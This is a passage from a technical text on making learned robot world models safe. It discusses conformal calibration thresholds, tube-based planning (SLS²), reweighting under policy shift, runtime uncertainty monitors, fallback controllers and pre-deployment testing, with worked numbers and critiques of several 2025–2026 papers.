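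These are the minimum numbers of calibration cases. At the minimum, the threshold is the largest error in the calibration set, so one bad record can make the margin too wide for the planner to find a plan. With 999 cases and an allowance of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-largest error, which is much less sensitive to a single record.

An engineer can also calibrate on whole runs, scoring each run by its largest error. Nine runs then give a finite threshold that a new run's error stays under throughout with 90% probability. At 1,000 steps per run, this takes about as much robot time as collecting 9,999 separate steps, but only the runs have to be exchangeable. Neighbouring steps within a run are usually very similar, so 9,999 steps from ten runs contain much less information than 9,999 independent steps.

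### Why coverage is an average

A coverage of 99% means that the model's error falls below the threshold in 99% of all new cases, but not necessarily in 99% of each kind of case. Suppose the arm touches something in 2% of its steps and moves freely in the rest. If the threshold covers every free step but only half of the contact steps, the overall coverage is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 99%. The guarantee holds even though the error exceeds the threshold in half of the contact steps, where damage is most likely.

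The engineer could calibrate contacts separately, but needs at least 99 of them for a 1% allowance. Contacts make up 2% of all steps, so that means recording about 5,000 steps. Separate calibration also works only for groups that someone has thought of in advance.

The probability is also an average over calibration sets. If the threshold is the largest of 99 independent errors, the chance that it covers less than 99% of new cases is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. The chance that it covers less than 97% is about 5%. An engineer who has calibrated once cannot tell from the calibration data whether the threshold is too low, and the only protection is a larger calibration set.

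### SLS²

Nath and colleagues' method, Safe Latent Space System Level Synthesis (SLS²), combines conformal thresholds with a planner. It has four calibrated or computed parts.

**Error ellipsoids.** For each calibration step, the program computes the prediction error e = s′ − f(s, u), where f is the transition model, s is the latent state with its recent changes, and s′ is the one that really followed. Errors are larger in some directions than in others, so a matrix Σ describes their typical shape. In one dimension, Σ is a single variance v, and training lowers

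½ (e²/v + ln v).

The first term penalises a variance that is too small for the observed errors, and the second penalises one that is too large. For a single error e, the best variance is v = e².

The matrix Σ may have the wrong scale, so a conformal threshold q rescales it. Each calibration error e has the score eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e, and q is the k-th smallest of these scores. The error set is the ellipsoid of all e with eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e ≤ q. Suppose the typical error is 0.01 in one direction and 0.03 in another, and q is 9. The ellipsoid then extends to 0.03 in the first direction and 0.09 in the second. An error of 0.04 in the first direction has a score of 16 and lies outside the ellipsoid, but the same error in the second direction lies well inside.

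A second ellipsoid, the in-domain region, encloses 90% of the calibration states, and the planner may use only states inside it. This keeps the robot only roughly near its data, because the ellipsoid also covers any gap in the middle of the data. The region also doesn't restrict actions, so the planner may choose an unrecorded action from a state inside the region if the model predicts that the next state is inside too.

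**Calibrated classifier.** The failure classifier c gives violations negative scores, as in the bag task. Nath and colleagues run it on held-out images of violations and compute a threshold η from the scores of those it wrongly classifies as safe. The planner accepts a state only if c is at least η. If new violations are exchangeable with the held-out ones, the classifier misses at most a chosen share of them.

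This last assumption is doubtful for a planner. The held-out violations are random positions in the forbidden region, many of them far from its boundary. A planner that looks for the shortest permitted route produces violations just inside the boundary, where a classifier is most often wrong. If the classifier misses 5% of the held-out violations, and those it misses are all near the boundary, it may miss most of the violations the robot commits.

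The planner chooses a sequence of states, called the nominal plan, and a feedback rule that corrects deviations from it. It then computes a tube around the plan, which contains every state the robot could reach if the errors stay inside the ellipsoids.

Feedback can limit how wide the tube grows. Suppose the state is a single number, each step adds an error of at most 0.01, and the model multiplies existing deviations by 1.2. Without feedback, the tube extends 0.01 to either side after one step, 0.022 after two and 0.26 after ten. If feedback reduces the factor to 0.6, the tube never extends further than 0.025. System level synthesis chooses the plan and the feedback together, using matrices that describe how an error at one step affects every later state and command. The corrections use up some of the robot's range of movement, so the planner also has to leave room for them within the motor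 limits.

The planner tightens each constraint according to the size of the tube. If the classifier's score changes by at most 5 per unit of latent distance and the tube extends 0.025 to either side, the score can be up to 0.125 lower at the edge than on the plan. With a threshold of η = 0.2, every planned state must therefore score at least 0.325. Without feedback, the last state of the ten-step plan would need a score of about 1.5, and there might be no plan that meets this requirement. The planner also penalises larger tubes, so it tends to choose routes on which errors stay small.

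### What the theorem covers

The theorem covers a plan of T steps and allows a total failure probability of δ, split equally among the steps. Calibration makes each step's error fall inside its ellipsoid with probability at least 1 − δ/T, so by the union bound all T errors do so with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, the encoded states of the real images stay inside their tube for the whole plan, and the commands stay inside theirs.

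This guarantee covers a single plan, and only if the robot follows it to the end using its feedback rule. But the robot replans after every action, so an 80-step episode involves 80 plans. In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) prove a result for replanning with an earlier version of the method that didn't use images. In their theorem, the error probabilities for the first step of each plan add up over the episode.

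The same sum leaves little of the SLS² guarantee. For the simulated task of moving a cube, the allowance is 0.1 and the horizon is 10 steps, so the first step of each plan uses up 1%. The guaranteed probability is 20% after 80 steps and zero after 100. For a rope task, Nath and colleagues set the allowance to 0.4. If that figure applies to a ten-step plan, the theorem guarantees 60% for one plan, and the sum reaches 100% after 25 steps. The recorded rope runs average about 80 steps. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out failure, though failure isn't necessarily likely, since an error outside the robot's ellipsoid often does no harm.

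Several other sources of error lie outside the 1 − δ:

- The classifier's misses have a separate allowance, which would have to be added at every step.
- The planner computes its tubes from a linear approximation of the model around the plan, with no term for the approximation error.
- To save time, it solves only one approximate problem per step and doesn't repeat the calculation until the plan settles.
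- It checks states only at the steps themselves, as with the cart and the post.
- No constraint requires the last state to be one from which a further safe plan exists. The planner may therefore find nothing acceptable at the next step.

Another concern is that the calibration data may overlap with the training data. The paper's main text describes them as held out, but the appendix states that they come from the same expert runs as the training data. If the model was trained on the same steps used for calibration, the measured errors are too small, and so are the ellipsoids. There are enough calibration cases, with between 40,000 and 100,000 left for setting the threshold in each task.

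### Simulated and hardware results

Nath and colleagues tested the planner on three simulated tasks. Reacher, a two-joint arm, had to avoid a range of angles at which it folds back on itself. In the cube task, the gripper had to stay below 9 cm, and in the rope task, two arms had to carry a rope over a bump on the table without touching it. The results table gives the share of runs without a violation, out of about 35 for each method on each task.

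| Method | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Constraint without tubes | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Constraint without tubes or in-domain region | 100% | 25% | 78% |
| Latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| No constraint | 0% | 0% | 54% |

The tubes made a large difference on the cube and rope tasks, where plans made without them passed close to the boundary and model errors led to crossings. On Reacher, the constraint alone was enough. Without the tubes, the in-domain region had no clear effect, since the differences between the two middle rows are small and go in opposite directions.

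The filter follows Nakamura and colleagues' design but was retrained on the latent states of SLS². On the rope task, Nath and colleagues found that its value function did not separate safe states from unsafe ones. These results therefore test that retraining as much as they test filters in general. Another comparison method penalised distance from recorded safe states, but this was evidently not enough on Reacher or the cube task, where it prevented no violations.

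Safety came with a lower success rate on the rope task, where SLS² reached the goal in 89% of runs and the filter reached it in all of them. SLS² had no violations in 35 runs, but its true violation rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. Counting violations also doesn't test the theorem directly. That would require counting how often the real latent state left the tube.

The planner took 0.36 seconds per step for Reacher and the cube, and 0.65 seconds for the rope. The recordings have 50 steps per second for Reacher and 20 for the cube and rope. A simulator can pause while the planner runs, but a moving robot would keep moving for many steps before the next command arrived.

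In hardware trials, two KUKA arms held a rope between them, and the planner moved the rope to match a goal image, stretching it in one example and moving it forward in another. The trials used only the nominal planner, without tubes or a safety constraint. They show that the latent model is good enough to steer a real rope from camera images, but they provide no evidence about safety on a physical robot.

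### A new policy changes the errors

The theorem assumes that the errors during planning are exchangeable with those in the calibration set. But a planner is meant to choose actions that the recorded controller might not have chosen. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) tests what happens to the coverage when the choice of actions changes but the robot and the model stay the same.

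Mittal and Gupta used a released DINO-WM model and 192 recorded steps from a physical Franka arm that picked up, pushed and folded things. The model's error increased with the size of the movement (correlation 0.80). They ranked the steps by size of movement on a scale g from −1 to 1. They then drew calibration steps with probabilities proportional to e^(−λg), which favours small movements, and test steps with probabilities proportional to e^(λg), which favours large ones. A larger λ makes the two sets more different. With λ = 1.5, the largest movements were about 20 times as likely in the test set as in the calibration set.

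Each trial used 500 calibration steps and 10,000 test steps, and the table shows averages over 50 trials with a target coverage of 90%.

| λ | Ordinary calibration | With learned weights | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

Under the strongest shift, nearly half of the errors exceeded a threshold that only one in ten should have exceeded. SLS²'s in-domain region could not have prevented this, because the shift changed only the proportions in which steps appeared. Every step in the test set was also available for calibration, so the robot never visited an unfamiliar state.

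### Weighting the calibration cases

The remedy is to give more weight to the calibration cases that the new policy makes more common. For a state s and an action a, the weight is

w(s, a) = [d_new(s) / d_old(s)] × [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)],

where d is how often the robot visits the state and π is how often it chooses the action there. If the new policy reaches a state twice as often and then chooses the action three times as often, the weight is 6. The result of an action must have the same distribution as before, so worn brakes break the method.

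The threshold is now a weighted one. When the robot is about to take a new step x, each calibration error counts with a share of

w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)].

The remaining share, which belongs to the new step, counts as an infinitely large error. The threshold is the smallest error for which the shares of all errors up to that size add up to at least 1 − α. If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary rule.

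Suppose 99 calibration steps consist of 90 slow ones with errors up to 1 cm and 9 fast ones with errors of 2 to 4 cm. The ordinary 90% threshold is the 90th smallest error, or 1 cm. If a new policy moves fast half the time, this threshold covers only half its steps. The correct weights are 0.55 for a slow step and 5.5 for a fast one. When the new step is fast, its own weight of 5.5 also counts toward the total. The cumulative share of the weight then reaches 90% only at the largest fast error, so the threshold rises to 4 cm.

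The threshold now depends on nine records, and the effective sample size expresses this loss as

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

In the example, it falls from 99 to about 33. Under Mittal and Gupta's strongest shift, it fell from 500 to 73. Coverage still recovered, but the thresholds were wider and varied more from trial to trial.

An engineer rarely knows the four frequencies in the formula, so Mittal and Gupta train a classifier to distinguish steps under the old policy from steps under the new one. If both groups are equally large and the classifier gives a step a probability h of being new, the weight is h/(1 − h), so h = 0.8 gives a weight of 4. The classifier needs only the states and actions, not their results. When the weights are wrong, the coverage falls short by at most the total variation distance between the true new distribution and the one the weights imply. This is the largest difference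 between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. For the learned weights, the distance was below 1 percentage point.

Limiting very large weights increases the effective sample but can reduce coverage. Under the strongest shift, a limit of 5 raised the effective sample from 73 to 125, but coverage fell from 90.9% to 83.8% because the limit made the calibration set represent a milder shift than the real one.

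The test conditions favoured learned weights because the classifier received the single quantity that defined the shift, and the true weights had exactly the form it could learn. A real planner changes many things at once in a latent state of hundreds of numbers. Mittal and Gupta also drew the calibration and test steps from the same 192 records, with repetition, so the test steps contained nothing new. They ran no planner, and each prediction covered a single step.

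A purely offline project has two further limits. Weighting the logged data can't help with an action that the log doesn't contain. And the engineer can learn which states the new policy visits only by running it or by forecasting them with the same model that the calibration is supposed to check.

### Calibrating on the plans that the planner selects

If the planner's choices change the errors, the engineer can run the planner first and calibrate on what it chooses. Chang and Ahmed (2026) do this for cars in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*. In each of 300 recorded drives from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, a planner received one traffic situation and 15 candidate paths for the next four seconds. It selected a path and predicted the smallest gap to any other road user. Chang and Ahmed then computed the gap that this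 path would have left in the recorded traffic.

The score of a drive is the predicted gap minus the real one, so it measures how much the prediction overestimated the gap. Because the scores come only from selected paths, they account for the planner's tendency to select paths whose gaps are overestimated. With 150 calibration drives and an allowed error rate of 10%, the correction is the 136th smallest score, which was 1.43 m. A path with a predicted gap of 2 m gets a guaranteed gap of 0.57 m, and a path with a predicted gap of 1 m gets no certificate.

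After this correction, 69% of the paths in the other 150 drives had a certificate, and the guaranteed gap held in 93% of the drives. Chang and Ahmed also tried a more pessimistic prediction, the average over the worst 10% of simulated traffic futures. It needed a correction of only 3 cm, 87% of the paths got a certificate, and the guaranteed gap held in 97% of the drives. The better prediction made the certificates more useful, and calibration kept the coverage above its target with both predictions.

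Here too, the guarantee is an average over cases. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately, the correction for the simple prediction was 0.15 m in Pittsburgh and 2.70 m in Singapore. The common value of 1.43 m is probably too large for Pittsburgh and too small for Singapore, though 50 drives per city is a small sample for this comparison.

Certified paths can also come too close more than 10% of the time, because the guarantee's 10% allowance is a share of all drives, including those without a certificate. If only 20% of paths were certified, half of those could come too close without exceeding the allowance. In the experiment with the pessimistic prediction, 3 of about 131 certified paths came too close.

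The method requires a planner that doesn't change after calibration. If the engineer uses the correction to make the planner choose other paths, the old scores no longer describe its choices. The problem is worse when a car plans repeatedly, because each choice affects the next situation. Chang and Ahmed tested repeated planning in 50 simulated scenarios with an uncalibrated margin of zero. If no candidate path met the margin, the car kept the planner's original path. They found no reliable improvement in the gaps and claim no guarantee for this version. They say a guarantee would require calibrating the complete, unchanged driving policy on separate drives. The recorded traffic also couldn't react to the selected paths, as real drivers would.

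For a robot arm, calibration of this kind means running the finished planner on the robot. An allowance of 10% requires at least nine complete runs, and an allowance of 1% requires at least 99. These runs take additional robot time, and some may violate the safety constraints.

### Planning outside the training data

SLS² forbids the robot to leave its data. Srinivasan and colleagues instead allow it for a while and widen the tubes. Their planner gives each calibration case a weight that falls with its distance d from the planned state and action,

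w = ρᵈ,

with ρ between 0 and 1, while the new case has a weight of 1. The total weight of the calibration cases must be at least 1/α − 1 for a finite threshold, which is the earlier minimum with weights in place of cases. With ρ = 0.5, a case at a distance of 5 has a weight of 0.03. A hundred such cases weigh only about 3 in total, far below the 99 needed for an allowance of 1%, so the threshold is infinite. The robot can't count on distant data to justify a narrow tube.

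These weights rest on the assumption that the distribution of errors changes gradually, by at most ε per unit of distance, and don't correct for a known change of policy. Coverage for a single planned state can then fall by at most 2ε times the weighted average distance to the calibration cases. With ε = 0.5 and an average distance of 0.1, that is 10 percentage points for a single step, as much as the whole allowance for a plan. Nobody can measure ε in a region without data, and the assumption fails at the edge of a patch of ice.

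Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car and a simulated quadcopter whose exact states were known to the planner. In one test, the car drove from start to goal in a region that was missing from the training data and in which the steering pulled it towards an obstacle. The prediction errors at first lay outside the ellipsoids, so the bound failed at the beginning of the drive. As the car added its own observations to the calibration set, the errors moved back inside. This happened sooner with 2,250 initial calibration cases than with 4,250, presumably because a larger stock of old data takes longer to outweigh. The recovery depends on new data, so this version of the method is no longer purely offline. (Adjusting the threshold during operation is one of the tasks of a runtime monitor.)

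In another test, the car drove between two separate training regions. A planner without tubes failed in 2 of 10 runs, a planner with round error sets of a fixed shape failed in 1, and the full method didn't fail. With the method, the quadcopter completed 8 of 10 flights around an obstacle, compared with 4 of 10 without it. One of the method's two failures was a numerical problem without a collision. Srinivasan and colleagues suspect that in the other, the tube didn't widen fast enough. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

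## Detecting model error while the robot runs

Calibration before use can't account for later changes, such as worn brakes or a wet floor. A runtime monitor checks for signs that the model has become unreliable, and if the monitor finds any, a fallback controller takes over. The monitor can compare the predictions of several models before the robot acts, which is early enough to stop the action but doesn't measure the real error. To measure that, it has to compare a prediction with the next image after the robot has acted.

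### Chance and ignorance

If a person pulls the same bag in the same way ten times, the sweets land in ten different places. The uncertainty from this chance variation is called aleatoric, and more recordings don't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the data. For example, a model trained only on soft bags predicts badly how a stiff one will tip, and recordings of stiff bags would correct that. A monitor for model error should respond only to epistemic uncertainty, or it will stop the robot every time the sweets roll unpredictably.

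An engineer can estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, by training an ensemble of networks on the same data with different random starting weights. Each network predicts a mean and a spread for the next latent state. The spread represents chance variation in that state, and the engineer estimates epistemic uncertainty from how much the networks disagree. Like the prediction heads trained for ANYmal, the networks tend to disagree outside the recorded data.

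The variance of the means is a common measure of disagreement, but it ignores the spread. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* presents a method called UNISafe, which uses the Jensen–Rényi divergence instead. This is the entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) of all the predictions combined, minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. For two networks that predict one number with the same spread σ and means Δ apart, it is

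D = ln 2 − ln(1 + exp(−Δ²/4σ²)).

Suppose one network predicts that a sweet will stop 10 cm from the bag and the other predicts 14 cm. If each prediction has a spread of 1 cm, D is 0.67, close to its maximum of 0.69. If each has a spread of 4 cm, D is 0.12, because the predictions largely overlap. The variance of the means is the same in both cases.

UNISafe trains five or ten small networks on the latent states of a finished, frozen world model. Training several complete world models would be slower, and each would have its own latent space that changed during training.

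### Setting the alarm threshold

UNISafe sets its threshold by split conformal prediction on whole held-out runs. For a real arm playing Jenga, it computed the 90th percentile of the disagreement across the steps of each of 30 runs, then used the 28th smallest of these 30 values as the threshold. With a probability of at least 90%, at most 10% of the steps in a new run of the same kind exceed this threshold.

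This limits false alarms but not missed detections, because the calibration runs contain no unfamiliar steps. At 15 steps a second, a 10% limit still allows 90 false alarms a minute. Limiting them to one an hour means allowing only 1 in 54,000 steps, which by the earlier rule takes at least 53,999 calibration steps. Waiting for three alarms in a row also removes many false alarms, but delays real ones by two steps.

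A test with a simulated car shows the effect of a wrong threshold. The car had to stay out of two strips at the edges of its area. None of its 1,000 recorded runs entered the strips, so the filter could recognize them as dangerous only because they were unfamiliar.

| Threshold for disagreement | Unsafe states missed | Safe states flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below the calibrated value | 3% | 15% |
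| Calibrated | 5% | 7% |
| 0.3 above the calibrated value | 56% | 1% |

Raising the threshold did far more harm than lowering it. But an engineer can't make this table for a real robot without examples of unfamiliar states, which calibration doesn't provide.

### Treating ignorance as a failure

An alarm alone doesn't tell the robot what to do next. UNISafe therefore adds unfamiliar transitions to the failure set before it computes the unsafe set. Its margin function is

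ℓ_new = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ℓ is the failure classifier's score, u is the disagreement about the step that led to the state, ε is the threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the state is a known failure or the step was too unfamiliar. UNISafe then solves the safety Bellman equation with this margin, as in an ordinary latent safety filter. The filter can thus turn the robot back while it still has a familiar way out.

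The disagreement has to be measured for the step from one state to the next, not just for the predicted state. In one example, a world model was trained without recordings of a car entering a forbidden area. When the imagined car drove in, the model moved it to a safe, familiar place elsewhere. A check of the predicted state alone would have found nothing unusual.

In a second car test, the log held 1,000 expert runs that avoided the unsafe set and 50 random ones. An ordinary latent filter missed 30% of the unsafe states and UNISafe missed 5%. From 181 difficult starting positions, the car stayed safe in 63% of runs with the ordinary filter and 82% with UNISafe. From about 10,000 safe starting positions, UNISafe gave no benefit, as the car stayed safe in 98% of runs with the ordinary filter and 97% with UNISafe. With 500 or more random runs in the log, the two filters classified states equally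 well. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* also reports that the program used the car's true position, which is not available to a real robot, to switch off the penalty for unfamiliarity outside the training area.

In the next task, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The log had 3,000 runs, and each filter had 1,000 test runs.

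| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe with variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Two methods that lower the value of unrecorded actions without measuring uncertainty failed in 33% and 41% of runs. The variance version failed slightly less often than the divergence version, although the paper says the divergence version had the lowest failure rate. The advantage of the divergence version is that the arm finished the task much more often. When the team varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks, the failure rate was 52% without a filter, 49% with the ordinary filter and 22% with UNISafe.

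In the Jenga test, a Franka arm had to take a block from a tower and put it on top. The log had 720 runs, 90 of which ended in a collapse. The team replayed the commands of 50 failed runs through each filter. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the ordinary filter and 8% with UNISafe, even though the ordinary filter had a stricter safety threshold. The replays can't show whether the arm would have completed the task, because the recorded commands no longer fit the situation once a filter intervenes.

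UNISafe also halts the robot and asks for human help if even the recovery policy's action causes disagreement above the threshold. In the examples shown, a differently coloured block didn't trigger a halt, but images very unlike the training data did. The statistical assurance covers only the detection of unfamiliar steps, and according to the paper, UNISafe doesn't guarantee zero failures.

### When the models agree and are wrong

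A prediction can be wrong even when disagreement is low. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Biased Dreams*, using recurrent state-space models on four simulated control tasks. When a long forecast started from an unfamiliar state, the model tended to pull it back to latent states common in training. Disagreement then fell, although the forecast no longer matched the real motion. A model that worked from joint readings became unstable instead, and its disagreement rose. Berger and colleagues describe their plots of this effect as qualitative observations, but they find that disagreement reliably reflects the uncertainty of a single step but not the error that builds up over a forecast.

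UNISafe's value function keeps the worst margin along a forecast, so one high disagreement reading at the start gives some protection even if later readings are low. But sometimes no reading is high. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) let a simulated car drive into a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times as fast as in training. The images and steering commands were familiar, so the networks made the same wrong prediction. Disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and UNISafe did not stop the car from hitting an obstacle.

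### A threshold that adapts

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) changes its error threshold after every step. It keeps a working error rate αₜ, sets the threshold so that a share αₜ of past errors lies above it, and then updates

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate and λ sets how fast αₜ adapts. errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the threshold (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit). With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and raises the threshold, while each hit raises αₜ by 0.01. Four hits cancel one miss, so in the long run about one step in five is a miss.

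After T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ)/(λT), which is 17/T with these settings and α₁ = 0.2. This holds for any sequence of errors, so the data don't have to be exchangeable. But after 100 steps, or about seven seconds at 15 steps a second, the bound allows a share of misses as high as 37%. The misses may also come in bursts. A long series of hits can raise αₜ to nearly 1, and it then takes about 25 misses in a row to bring it down to zero. Every error may exceed the threshold during those 1.7 seconds, which is long enough for a crash, even though the filter meets the 20% target in the long run.

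*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies ACI to latent safety filters in a method called ACoFi. The filter predicts how safe an action is, recalculates that value from the next image, and records how much the prediction overestimated it. After large overestimates, the filter requires a higher predicted value before it lets the task policy act.

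ACoFi was compared with a fixed threshold in a simulated driving task with obstacles, over 25 runs of 1,000 steps. The learned safety value was too low on 140 steps per run with the fixed threshold, on 36 with ACoFi at α = 0.2 and on 20 at α = 0.1. All three filters greatly reduced the number of goals the car reached, from 5.9 per run without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold, 1.2 with ACoFi at α = 0.2 and 0.8 at α = 0.1.

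These counts and the guarantee both concern the learned value function, not collisions. The guarantee, which Huriot and colleagues call soft, limits the share of all steps on which the learned value falls below a predicted bound. They also state this limit for the task policy's steps alone, but that doesn't follow. At α = 0.2, the recovery policy took about 424 of the 1,000 steps, so all 200 permitted misses could fall among the task policy's roughly 576 steps, or 35% of them.

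In the slippery zone, ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps and the car collided. Cao and Bansal explain that the score compares the value function with a target computed from the same value function. If both were learned in a wrong model, they can match and still be wrong about the floor.

### Measuring the prediction error directly

Cao and Bansal instead compare the predicted latent state ẑₜ with the state zₜ that the encoder computes from the new image. The error is eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖. ACI turns the recorded errors into a radius q, and the filter searches all latent states within q of the next prediction for the one with the lowest safety value. It evaluates the proposed action by that lowest value.

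Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.5, the value changes by 2 per unit of latent distance, and the filter intervenes at 0.15 or below. Within a radius of 0.1, the worst value is 0.3, so the filter allows the action. If recent errors have raised the radius to 0.2, the worst value is 0.1, so the recovery policy takes over. When the model predicts well, the radius shrinks again.

A very large radius would include latent states that match no real scene, so Cao and Bansal cap it at q_max, which they calibrate on whole runs. The filter starts at this cap because it has no past errors to use yet. In the slippery zone, the error rose at once, and the filter steered the car away in time.

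They then simulated a Franka arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The log had 3,000 scripted runs, of which 1,286 were failures. Under unchanged conditions, their filter had the fewest failures of all the methods. When they disturbed the model by changing the length of its time step or delaying the images by up to four steps, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the ordinary filter or ACoFi. UNISafe had even fewer failures, but it often stalled because it treated so many states as unfamiliar. Their filter also left more runs unfinished, since the task policy had never learned to resume after an intervention.

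In the hardware test, a Franka arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and a run failed if the tomato landed outside. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful runs with each of four filters under each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. Under normal conditions, all the filters prevented many failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures, but the ordinary filter and ACoFi prevented few. When images were delayed by ten steps, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best.

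The delayed-image condition favours the new filter because delay creates a mismatch between prediction and observation, which is what the filter measures. The method can't detect an error that the sensors don't show, such as a wrong guess about whether an opaque bottle contains rice. The worst-case search raised the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps a second.

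The theorem limits how often the error exceeds the radius. With the hardware settings, the fraction of steps on which this happens is at most 0.45 + 17/T, with a probability of at least 75%. This limit is weak even for a long run, and it covers latent errors, not how often the robot spills tomatoes. Cao and Bansal say their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. They also note that filtering can break the exchangeability the theorem relies on. If the calibration runs contain no recovery actions, q_max may be too small for the errors that occur once the filter intervenes. The theorem needs exchangeability because of this cap, since ACI alone doesn't require it.

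### Forecasting the chance of staying safe

A monitor can also forecast danger. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) estimates from recent images and actions the probability that a robot will be safe k steps later. Some of its predictors compute this probability directly from images. Others use a world model to forecast future latent states or images and then judge whether these are safe.

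To calibrate the forecasts, the program sorts them into groups of equal size and repeatedly draws samples from each group. For every sample, it compares the average forecast with the share of cases that were safe. A conformal threshold c then bounds this difference with a chosen probability. If the forecast is 0.9 and c is 0.05, the interval is 0.85 to 0.95. The interval describes an average over similar forecasts in that dataset, not the chance of safety in one particular situation. The cases must come from independent runs.

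Mao and colleagues tested the predictors on a simulated racing car and cart-pole system, and on small physical racing cars. Predictors with a separate world model did better over long horizons. Because forecast images can be distorted, the program also adjusts the safety classifier until it gives the same confident answer for several altered copies of an image. Mao and colleagues report far fewer false positives with this adjustment, though the classifier can still be confident and wrong.

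Their formal definition covers only the state at step k. A car that leaves the track and returns before step k counts as safe, so a monitor would also need forecasts for the steps between now and k.

| Method | What it limits | Over what period |
|---|---|---|
| UNISafe | False alarms on familiar steps | One new run, with a chosen probability |
| ACoFi | Learned values below their predicted bound | The long-run average |
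| Cao and Bansal | Latent errors outside the radius | One new run, with a chosen probability |
| Mao and colleagues | Error of the average forecast in a group | New averages from the same dataset |

None of these methods limits the number of real violations.

### Designing the fallback

The fallback controller needs as much design work as the alarm. A slow arm with nothing in its gripper can usually just stop. A walking robot that freezes with one foot in the air may fall, so it has to take a few more steps to reach a stable stance. An arm holding a load must keep its grip when it stops, and if it's pouring from a jug, it must first turn the jug upright. For each task, the engineer should list the states in which the alarm could go off and check that the fallback works from all of them.

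The fallback should also depend as little as possible on the model that has just proved unreliable. UNISafe, ACoFi and Cao and Bansal's filter all switch to a recovery policy trained inside the world model. Huriot and colleagues state that ACoFi doesn't certify this policy as safe. A brake that works without camera images avoids this problem, but a change in the environment can make it less effective too.

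Suppose the cart from the earlier examples drives at speed v and has brakes of b = 4 m/s². With the ACI settings above, it can take five misses in a row for αₜ to fall from 0.2 to zero and the radius to reach its cap. That is 0.33 seconds at 15 steps a second. If the calculation takes 0.04 seconds and the brakes respond after 0.13 seconds, the total delay τ is 0.5 seconds. The cart then needs a distance of

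vτ + v²/(2b).

On a slippery floor that halves the braking to 2 m/s², the distances are longer.

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Total with normal braking | Total on the slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.28 m | 0.31 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.75 m | 1.03 m | 1.31 m |
| 3 m/s | 1.50 m | 2.63 m | 3.75 m |

The same formula gives the latest time at which an alarm is still useful. If the cart is 2 m from a wall and moving at 3 m/s when the model error first appears, normal braking takes 1.125 m. The cart covers the remaining 0.875 m in 0.29 seconds. This alarm takes longer than that, so it comes too late. On the slippery floor, braking takes 2.25 m, which is more than the distance to the wall, so even an immediate alarm can't prevent the crash.

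A faster alarm therefore isn't always enough, and the engineer may have to lower the speed limit. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the cart must drive no faster than 1.24 m/s to stop within 1 m on the slippery floor.

A fallback can also work in stages. Most of the failed safety checks in Younger's tests were false alarms, so a full stop after each one would make the robot almost useless. Slowing down first disrupts its work less. Once the cart has slowed from 3 to 1.5 m/s, it needs 1.31 m to stop on the slippery floor instead of 3.75 m, and the monitor has more time to check whether the alarm was real.

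## Testing the finished system before it is used

Before testing, the engineer freezes every part of the system, including the networks, thresholds, planner settings and fallback controller, because a test result applies only to the version tested. The engineer then starts with the tests that take the least effort and ends with the riskiest, so that most faults show up before the robot moves.

### The classifier on held-out violations

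The engineer sets aside whole runs that were not used for training or calibration and counts how many of their violations the classifier misses. Each run should count only once, because neighbouring frames show the same spilled sweet. If the classifier finds 59 out of 59 violations, its true miss rate is below 5%, at 95% confidence. Torn bags require a separate set of 59 examples, because good results on spills don't show how often the classifier misses torn bags.

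Testing requires some source that determines whether a violation really occurred. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 163 works, calls this source the evaluation oracle and says that test reports should name the oracle and state which aspects of reality it leaves out. For the bag, a scale under the table could serve as the oracle. It would register a sweet that lands behind the bag, where neither the camera nor the people labelling its images can see it, but would miss one that rolls onto the floor.

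### The world model on the planner's own plans

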